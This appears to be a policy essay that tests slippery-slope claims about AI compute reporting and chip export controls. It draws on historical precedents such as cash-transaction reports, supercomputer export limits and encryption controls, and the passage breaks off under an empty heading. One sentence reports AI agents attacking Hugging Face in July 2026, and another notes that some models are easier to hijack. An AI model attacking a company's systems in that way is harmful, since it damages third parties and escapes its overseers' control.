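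Officials also widened the rule on purpose. Some customers split large deposits to stay under $10,000, so in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up the transactions each person made in a day. Later laws and regulations required more kinds of business to report, and by 2023 casinos were filing about 10% of the reports. The form now has 57 fields. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, added a field for the customer's gender after police agencies said the new fields would help their searches. When GAO surveyed those agencies, about 60% said they rarely or never used the gender field.

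The original rule caused some of this widening. People split deposits only because there was a threshold to avoid, so the 1987 change responded to evasion that the rule had created. Inflation would have happened anyway, but it widened the rule only because the Treasury had chosen a fixed dollar figure. The case is weaker for the suspicious-activity reports that Congress authorised in 1992, because Congress might have wanted them even if banks had never reported ordinary cash transactions.

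Attempts to shrink the system had little effect. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that banks could file far fewer reports without harming law enforcement, and Congress ordered exemptions for some customers the same year. But many large banks hardly use the exemptions, because documenting an exemption takes longer than filing a report. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008), filings had passed 15 million a year by 2006. Another law gave the Treasury until January 2022 to review the threshold, but the Treasury had not reported by July 2024.

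Police agencies are one reason. They opened only about 5.4% of the reports from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's own search system, but 91% of the agencies in GAO's survey called the reports important to their work. In the same survey, 76% expected a higher threshold to make it harder to fight crime, and about half thought a lower threshold would help them. Whether the widening was bad therefore depends partly on how much one values a few useful records among millions about lawful transactions.

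Since 2025 the rule has been under pressure both to expand and to shrink. In March 2025, ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) reported that currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in 30 border ZIP codes would have to report cash transactions above $200. FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025) gave drug cartels as the reason. Such orders last at most 180 days, but FinCEN has kept renewing this one in altered form. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the September 2026 version, which has a $1,000 threshold and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 2027.

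These orders are good evidence of a cost-lowering slope, because FinCEN needed no new statute for them and the businesses file the same type of report through the existing electronic system.

Over the same period, banks came closer to getting a higher national threshold. In January 2026, a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The American Bankers Association supported the bill, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was also considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), but the threshold was still $10,000.

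In November 2026 FinCEN also dropped a planned extension, a six-year-old proposal to collect more information about payments across the US border, as Keely (2026) reports in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The proposal would have lowered the threshold for keeping and passing on customers' details from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

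### High-performance computers

At the start of the 1990s, US export rules defined a supercomputer as a machine that performed more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By the end of the decade, many home computers were faster than that. In response, the government repeatedly raised its thresholds.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
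| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures define a supercomputer. The others are the speeds above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence. Military buyers had a lower limit than civilian buyers until the government merged the two in 2000, and the figures before then use the military limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted the same seven revisions and put the total increase at nearly a thousandfold.

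The government also loosened the rule for particular countries. The 1999 change moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland into the least restricted group, according to the Federal Register's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). An earlier GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, found that the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

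Technical progress was the underlying cause, and officials planned for it. In *High Performance Computers* (2001), the Commerce Department promised to review the limits every six months so that they would not cover mass-market machines. But industry also heavily influenced the timing. The January 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. In his report to Congress, the President justified the increase by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making such a machine in May 2002. Officials had relied on what the companies told them and had done little to assess how foreign armed forces might use the computers.

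The State Department replied that the limits no longer worked anyway, because a country could link several weaker computers. A Defense Department analysis had concluded in October 2001 that linked machines were not as capable as a single powerful one. The dispute resembles the one over whether developers could spread a large training run across many small machines.

Congress tightened one part of the rule. Since 1996, exporters had had to check whether a buyer was a military user whose purchase required a licence. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* describes how Congress then made exporters notify the Commerce Department before such sales. This fits the idea that officials extend rules to avoid blame for evasion, but Congress was repairing a rule that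 the government had just relaxed.

By 2006 the government had adopted a new measure of computer performance and removed the special section on high-performance computers from its export regulations, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The rule shrank if the comparison ends there, but a comparison that continues to the present has to include the current restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

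The original limit did contribute to its own relaxation. American manufacturers lost sales because of it as their ordinary products became faster, which gave them a reason to lobby. But they would have had much less to complain about if chips had not become faster.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

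The government used this limit to press companies to develop "key recovery", a way for police with legal authorisation to obtain a user's key. Executive Order 13026 of November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In September 1997 the House intelligence committee approved a version of a bill that would have required police access to encryption sold inside the United States as well.

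Someone who warned that export limits would lead to controls on Americans' encryption would have been right about what some officials wanted, and the export limit gave those officials a bargaining tool for getting it. But the committee's version never became law, and in late 1998 the Commerce Department dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

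Several pressures led to this reversal, and it is hard to say which was decisive. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The shorter keys were no longer safe for business. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and a 1999 survey led by George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. The limit was therefore losing American companies customers without keeping encryption from foreigners.

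Those companies had strong support in Congress, where by 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Ordinary people had begun to shop and bank online, so the demand for strong encryption no longer came only from specialists. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The judges held that requiring a licence to publish source code, the text that programmers write, violated free speech. The full court soon withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government had reason to fear another defeat.

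### Company ownership

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, in order to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous companies. A 2016 regulation already required banks to identify the main owners of their corporate customers, and the Act extended that idea. A comparison that starts in 2021 therefore includes only the later retreat and leaves out the expansion that began in 2016.

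Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file in the first year. Companies with more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in revenue were exempt. GAO cites FinCEN's estimate that roughly 321,000 companies met this exemption, so nearly all the work fell on small businesses.

A small-business association challenged the law in court and won a ruling in March 2024 that protected its own members. In December a Texas judge blocked the law nationwide, but the Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025. No nationwide order was in force when the Treasury announced on 2 March that it would not enforce the law against US citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN formally exempted them later that month. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report.

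The lawsuits delayed the rule, but a new administration ended it for domestic companies. The administration could act quickly because Congress had let the Treasury exempt more kinds of company. Critics of compute rules worry that agencies could widen a rule without another vote, but here an agency used similar freedom to narrow one. The law's burden on small businesses helped create the opposition and so contributed to the rule's retreat, though a different election result might still have saved it.

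Banks still have their older duty to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that becomes a customer, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains. Since February 2026 FinCEN has let banks repeat these checks less often, and in November it proposed to write that relief into the regulation. The same proposal would expressly let banks ask owners about their immigration status and permission to work. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) traces the immigration provisions to an executive order by President Trump, and warns that later administrations may examine whether banks shared the information to help with immigration enforcement. The banks' duty has become lighter, but if FinCEN adopts the proposal, a check designed to catch money launderers will have gained another use, which a count of reports or thresholds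 would not show.

### How far the pattern goes

Of these four rules, one mostly widened and three mostly shrank. Four cases are too few to give a base rate for widening. Even in a random sample of similar rules, one widening in four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from less than 1% to about 81%, at the 95% confidence level. These four were not chosen at random, so the true share is even less certain.

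The cases are more useful for comparing what happened when a threshold stayed the same. Inflation brought cash transactions of smaller real value under the cash rule, and progress brought ordinary computers under the computer rule. The executive branch could raise either threshold without a new statute. It raised the computer threshold seven times in eight years but left the cash threshold unchanged for more than fifty years.

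The difference probably lies in who bore the cost and how much it mattered to them. A computer maker that could not get a licence might lose a whole order to a foreign competitor. A bank lost no sale by filing a cash report, and rival US banks had to file them too. Each report cost about $3.40 to file according to FinCEN's figures, or between $10 and $81 according to some banks. Banks are as well organised as computer makers, so organisation alone was not enough. They also faced police agencies that wanted to keep the data. The customers whose details went into the database had only a few privacy groups to speak for them.

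The ownership law complicates this explanation because its costs fell on millions of small companies, which should have been hard to organise. But each company had to file its own report, so its owners could hardly overlook the requirement, and existing trade associations could take their complaints to court. Bank customers, by contrast, may never learn that a bank has reported them.

A fixed threshold may therefore be most likely to keep covering more people when those newly covered hardly notice and when officials find the extra records useful. These four cases suggested that explanation, so they cannot test it. A fair test would need other rules, chosen before anyone looked up how they turned out.

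## Applying the checks to compute reporting

Governments have adopted, repealed and copied several reporting duties since 2023, so there is some evidence of how such rules change over time. A government can widen a reporting rule by asking more of the companies it already covers, or by extending it to new people. So far, governments have mostly asked more of the same few companies, although critics mostly warn about extending the rules to new people.

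### What each rule collects

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to describe their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

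The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also enforces export controls, sent a compulsory survey to developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to tell BIS every quarter about any large training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025.

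The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of models between the two figures have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of their training data.

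Three American states have since passed their own laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

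| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | 10²⁶ operations | Report training runs and large clusters to BIS | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test models, report incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
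| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### Whether the records could help license home hardware

The details in these filings would be hardly more useful than a bare list of developers for finding the owners of home computers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer's yearly disclosure statement identifies its offices, main owners and contacts. The federal reports would have given the location of machines, but only for clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips, which would cost some $4 billion, or a million fast home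 graphics cards.

The order's biological threshold was much closer to what ordinary researchers could reach, since eight H100s could cross it in about a year. BIS planned to cover models above that threshold in a separate survey. Its main proposal also applied to any individual in the United States, and its definition of "company" could include universities and research centres. BIS could therefore have extended the rule to academics just by lowering the main threshold far enough.

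The figure is lower because, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. The article also concedes that they may need so little compute that a threshold eventually becomes impractical. Officials would then need a different test, such as what data the developer used, which is harder to verify than compute.

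### What the order left behind

BIS already had most of the powers and procedures it needed to collect reports under Order 14110, so the order added less than its critics might suppose. The bureau regularly surveys industries that matter to the armed forces, and it planned to collect the AI reports under an existing approval for those surveys. The developers' answers from 2024 and the text of the proposed rule might save a future administration some time, but anyone reviving the rule would still rely mainly on powers that predate the order.

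Those powers come from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply national defence. It lets the president demand reports from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Critics can fairly object that this turns an emergency production law into a way to regulate AI without a vote in Congress. BIS argued that weapons makers will need advanced models, so the government must know which models exist and whether they are safe and reliable. A similar argument would apply to almost any technology the armed forces might one day use.

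Defenders can reply that the act expressly authorises studies of industry, and that BIS was claiming only the power to ask questions, not to stop a training run. A rule that rests on an executive order is also easy to remove, as President Trump showed on his first day. These replies make licensing under the same power look unlikely, but they leave open how much BIS could ask. Its proposal listed topics the questions had to cover and said the questions "may not be limited to" them.

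The president could have used the act without Order 14110, and a later president could use it again if Congress keeps those powers in force. This matters for the slippery-slope argument because the order did not create the legal power, though it may have made such a use seem more normal.

### From disclosure to audits

The best evidence for a slope is the step from California's disclosure law, SB 53, to Illinois's audit law. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reports that Illinois's legislature passed its law on 29 May 2026, with an audit requirement that neither California nor New York had. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the step as a move from transparency to verification.

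The most widely reported AI incident of 2026 came too late to explain this, though it may affect what legislatures do next. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 11–13 July. By then the Illinois governor had already signed the law. Members of Congress from both parties had published a draft bill on 4 June that would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

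California's law probably made the Illinois law easier to write, which is an example of a cost-lowering slope. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Auditors in Illinois will also check whether a developer has written, published and followed the kind of safety framework that California had already required.

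However, proposals for compulsory audits are older than any of these laws. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly third-party audit. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the state bills that followed as a shift toward transparency that was partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047. California's legislature therefore passed the broader rule first and settled for disclosure after the veto. Illinois's return to audits could mean that disclosure laws had made them easier to pass, or that their supporters had wanted them all along.

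Some supporters did present disclosure as a first step. Brookings describes California's approach as a way to "build the evidence base needed for future regulation". But SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when Illinois acted, which left little time for evidence to build up or for voters to lose patience with evasion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to another cause, renewed attention to models' risks prompted by recent advances in what they can do.

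Disclosure laws probably provided a template, while much of the demand for audits came from other sources. We cannot tell from this evidence how Illinois would have voted without California's example. A stronger test would compare states that considered audits before the template existed with states that considered them afterward, and would include interviews with their legislators about what changed their votes.

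Congress could interrupt this movement from state to state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would also stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would make further widening by the states much harder. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, which would allow the widening to continue.

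### Which officials gain power

In Illinois, the emergency management agency handles most of the paperwork and the attorney general can sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York gives the main oversight role to its Department of Financial Services, and the EU gives it to the Commission, which can tell a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

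From January 2027, the Illinois law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the agency has no stated power to reject a complete statement because it dislikes the developer or thinks the model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which a company with $500 million in revenue could pay for years.

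A legislature that wanted real licensing would have to add grounds for refusal, experts to judge them and a right of appeal. The audits could supply some of the expertise. A fairly short amendment making a favourable audit a condition for filing the statement would create a simple licensing scheme. The audits would not be enough to show that a model was safe, because the law requires the auditor to check only whether the developer has complied with its duties.

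The law also makes large developers pay the whole cost of running it, in shares based on the agency's own estimate. This gives legislators one less reason to limit the agency's work, and it fits Niskanen's picture of officials who know their costs better than anyone else. But the companies charged are few and rich, and they can afford to dispute what they owe. The law's history shows no sign of an agency seeking a larger role. The Daily Herald reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, the AI company Anthropic and the emergency agency itself. The amendments clarified what auditors should examine, protected companies' private information and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

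Much of what companies file will stay secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice if a rule widens. Illinois exempts incident reports, assessments of internal risks and unredacted audits from its freedom of information law, though officials can pass the incident reports to the federal government or other state agencies. Under the Defense Production Act, BIS could not have published what companies told it unless the president decided that keeping it secret would harm the national defence.

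Secrecy is useful here because a public description of how a company guards its model would help thieves. Illinois also requires companies to publish a redacted version of each audit, and from 2029 the agency must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. Agencies could go further by publishing their blank forms and standard questions, so that readers could see when officials began to ask for more without learning any company's answers.

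### Which way the thresholds have moved

The American threshold has stayed at 10²⁶ operations since Order 14110 set it in 2023. The same figure appears in SB 1047, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. It covers more models than it did, as expected when compute gets cheaper. In 2024 BIS thought that all or virtually all models in use were below the threshold. By October 2025, a few models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI had crossed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

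The states' revenue test prevents some of the drift. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue will not need an audit or a safety framework, however cheap a large training run becomes. It will still have to publish a short report on its model and tell the state about serious incidents.

BIS's proposal changed the order's definition of a large cluster in two ways. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 gigabits a second to 300, which would have excluded some clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, which could have brought others in.

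Critics object that such changes need no new law. Order 14110 let the commerce secretary revise its thresholds, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend the EU's figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports this flexibility and suggests Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. That would be quick, but newly covered developers could object only once the rule applied to them.

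The main reply is that the developers covered by a fixed threshold also change over time, and officials may need to act quickly to keep small developers out. The Commission can raise its threshold as well as lower it, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block an amendment. BIS expected its updates to limit how many companies the rule would reach. Some critics of SB 1047 complained that it was too rigid. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they feared its threshold would come to cover routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities.

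A legislature could meet both concerns by letting an agency raise a threshold on its own but requiring a vote to lower it. Illinois is stricter, because its statute sets the threshold and the agency may only recommend changes. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state's thresholds should change.

The Carnegie Endowment says that report is needed partly because more efficient methods could produce risky models below the 10²⁶ threshold. It mentions models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fall below the threshold although US government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar American models. If California lowered the threshold to cover such models, that would be a sign that it had begun to track a fixed capability.

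### How likely each wider rule is

The best-supported prediction is *deeper duties on large developers*. Illinois has already added audits, and the federal proposals would extend them more widely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making frontier developers adopt safety frameworks. Whether audits are harmful is a separate question. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer object to the cost of state AI regulation in general, so part of their case applies to the disclosure laws themselves.

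Licences for the largest training runs are plausible too, and reporting laws make them somewhat more likely by providing definitions and experienced officials. Illinois has also added a filing that a later legislature could turn into a permit. But licensing had supporters before any state law passed. In 2024 a group of four US senators proposed licences for deploying advanced models, and a separate proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required a permit before training or deploying the largest ones. Crowell & Moring also describe growing support in both parties for measures ranging from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, and a licence may look moderate next to a ban. Since these ideas draw support from fears about AI itself, repealing a reporting law would probably do little to stop them.

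The duties could also spread to smaller developers and other businesses. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate Illinois bill, would require large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers to publish safety plans. A small company with eight H100s could already reach the EU's 10²³ figure, at which light duties begin. Reporting laws make such extensions moderately more likely where an agency can lower the threshold alone, and less so where the legislature has to vote.

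The argument that compute reporting will lead to licences for personal hardware is very weak. None of these rules requires a record of who owns a home computer, and the American threshold would have to fall about a thousandfold to cover even eight specialised chips. A government might one day want such licences because training had become cheap, but the information it had collected on OpenAI would be of little help in introducing them.

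Reporting duties also do little to bring about surveillance of ordinary users. The filings cover companies' models, security and accidents, and do not routinely include customers' names or conversations. An incident report might describe what one user did, but officials who wanted to read people's requests would need a new source of data. Cloud companies are a more likely source than developers' reports.

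Political control over who may compute is a more serious worry. A hostile administration could use advance notice of training runs to choose which projects to obstruct, and could wear down a company it disliked with open-ended questions and short deadlines. But to stop a project outright, officials need a power to refuse or withdraw something. BIS did not claim such a power and Illinois has not granted one, but the Commission has one for models on the European market. The risk therefore depends less on the reports than on the enforcement powers that accompany them, and on whether a company can challenge the use of those powers in court.

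## Applying the checks to chip controls

The United States has changed its limits on AI chip exports every year since 2022, sometimes tightening them and sometimes relaxing them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has turned an optional program for locating its chips into a requirement for some foreign customers. Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. Nearly all of this concerns chips outside the United States, so a critic who predicts more licence requirements for Malaysian data centres needs different evidence from one who predicts that American gamers will need licences.

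### How the export limits have changed

Before 2022 the United States mainly restricted sales to particular Chinese organisations and for particular military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in China. The bureau has revised the limits repeatedly since.

| Date | Main change | Direction | Reason that BIS gave |
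|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and some chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter | China could use them for weapons, military planning and surveillance |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, and licences for more countries | Tighter | Some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training AI, and buyers might get round the rule |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking tools, including some made abroad | Tighter | China was building a self-sufficient chip industry to serve its armed forces |
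| January 2025 | Licences for advanced chips going anywhere in the world | Tighter, but never enforced | Chinese companies were getting chips, or the use of them, through other countries |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks by chip factories on their customers' designs | Tighter | Customers could misstate a chip's performance |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on selling Nvidia's H200 to China | Looser, with conditions | The change would secure the benefits of American leadership in AI |
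| November 2026 | Repeal of the worldwide rule, and licences for five more countries | Mixed | The five countries had a higher risk of passing chips on |

The worldwide rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the largest extension. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes its three tiers. Nineteen low-risk countries could have bought chips almost freely, 25 embargoed countries almost none, and the rest up to a limit. The rule would also have placed the first export controls on AI model weights.

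Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It was responding to complaints from the industry and foreign governments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD had argued that the rule could push countries to buy from China instead.

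BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS repealed it in a new rule that is mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can add other countries later.

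Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the Commerce Department submitted a draft of another worldwide scheme for review in late February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The draft would have required foreign buyers to allow on-site inspections by American officials, and operators of the largest clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure.

The H200 decision began with President Trump, who announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China if the US government received 25%, as JD Supra (2026) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers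 each one if the exporter meets several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half the total sold for use in the United States.
- The buyer must check its own customers, and BIS must receive a list of any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
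- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and confirm that the chips are not for military use.
- An independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment to confirm that they perform as described.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

The ban therefore became narrower, while the oversight of each permitted sale became more detailed. Two of the conditions resemble measures the government had just abandoned. The worldwide rule would have controlled model weights, and the GAIN AI Act, a bill Congress dropped in 2025, would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips. Counting abandoned rules can thus exaggerate a retreat, though the resemblance doesn't show that the abandoned measures led to the conditions.

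### What drove each change

Rivalry with China is part of every reason BIS gave for tightening the limits. That alone is weak support for a slippery-slope argument, because the rivalry would have continued without the 2022 rule. The later changes support the argument only if they dealt with problems the rule had created or used something it had put in place.

The 2022 rule was partly a response to the failure of narrower ones. Earlier controls on helping weapons programmes generally applied only when an American knew about the forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made such uses hard to identify, so BIS restricted the most advanced technology regardless of the buyer. It also asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was needed. Critics can fairly call this an early sign of widening, though companies could also respond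 by asking for narrower limits.

The 2022 rule clearly caused some of the widening in 2023. Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept them within the 2022 limits. BIS then found that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and it restricted those too (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). Nvidia's redesign resembles splitting bank deposits to stay under $10,000, except that Nvidia was obeying the law. Without the 2022 limits, it would have had no reason to make the slower versions.

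The same revision extended the licence requirement to more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it would by default approve licences for sales to countries outside its most restricted group, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in one of the countries in that group.

The December 2024 changes are harder to attribute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, which points to rivalry as the cause. It also wrote that China had responded to the existing limits by funding its own toolmakers and building alternative suppliers. The limits probably sped up a policy China already had, and BIS then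 tightened them to counter the result.

Evasion is the best explanation for the January 2025 rule on chip factories. In 2023, BIS warned factories to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and fast memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The new rule required factories and packaging companies to get a licence for certain advanced chips unless they could rely on an approved company or pass other checks. This is close to an enforcement-need slope, except that officials rather than voters lost patience with evasion.

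The 2022 rule also made later ones easier to write. BIS had created a legal category for advanced chips, which it could then amend, and had trained staff to answer companies' questions. But its legal power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS control exports without a new vote in Congress and exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

BIS can use the same power to relax a limit. It tightened the limits repeatedly under President Biden, but under President Trump it dropped the worldwide rule and allowed H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explained the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The change of president explains much of this reversal, but not the licences for five more countries, which the Trump administration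 introduced itself.

### From optional software to a requirement

An export limit does little if buyers can secretly send the chips on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes several suspected cases. In the largest prosecution, the US government accuses people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme involved false paperwork and dummy servers, and the real machines were shipped out after inspections.

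In December 2025, Nvidia released a tool that could help, though it did not require anyone to use it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a program that data-centre operators install on their servers. The program sends information about temperature, power use and location to an online service run by Nvidia. Customers can inspect the program's code, and it cannot switch off a chip or change what the chip does. Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it.

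The software, called Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's location partly from how long signals take to travel across a network. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a genuine reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out a data centre in mainland China. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer without faking the reply. On some newer chips, the software can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

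Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 6 November Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the programme to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. The software was still voluntary for everyone else.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that this will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects a data centre. Nvidia will also physically check the chips after delivery. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips,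 about as many as one very large data centre holds, but it did not announce a starting date or any penalties.

An optional management tool became a requirement for one class of customer in about a year, without a law. This is a fast example of the function creep that Vipra warned about. The main changes were in who must run the software and how inspectors use the results. The software reports where a chip is and how heavily it is used, but there is no sign that it reads what customers compute.

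### Whether the tool eased the mandate

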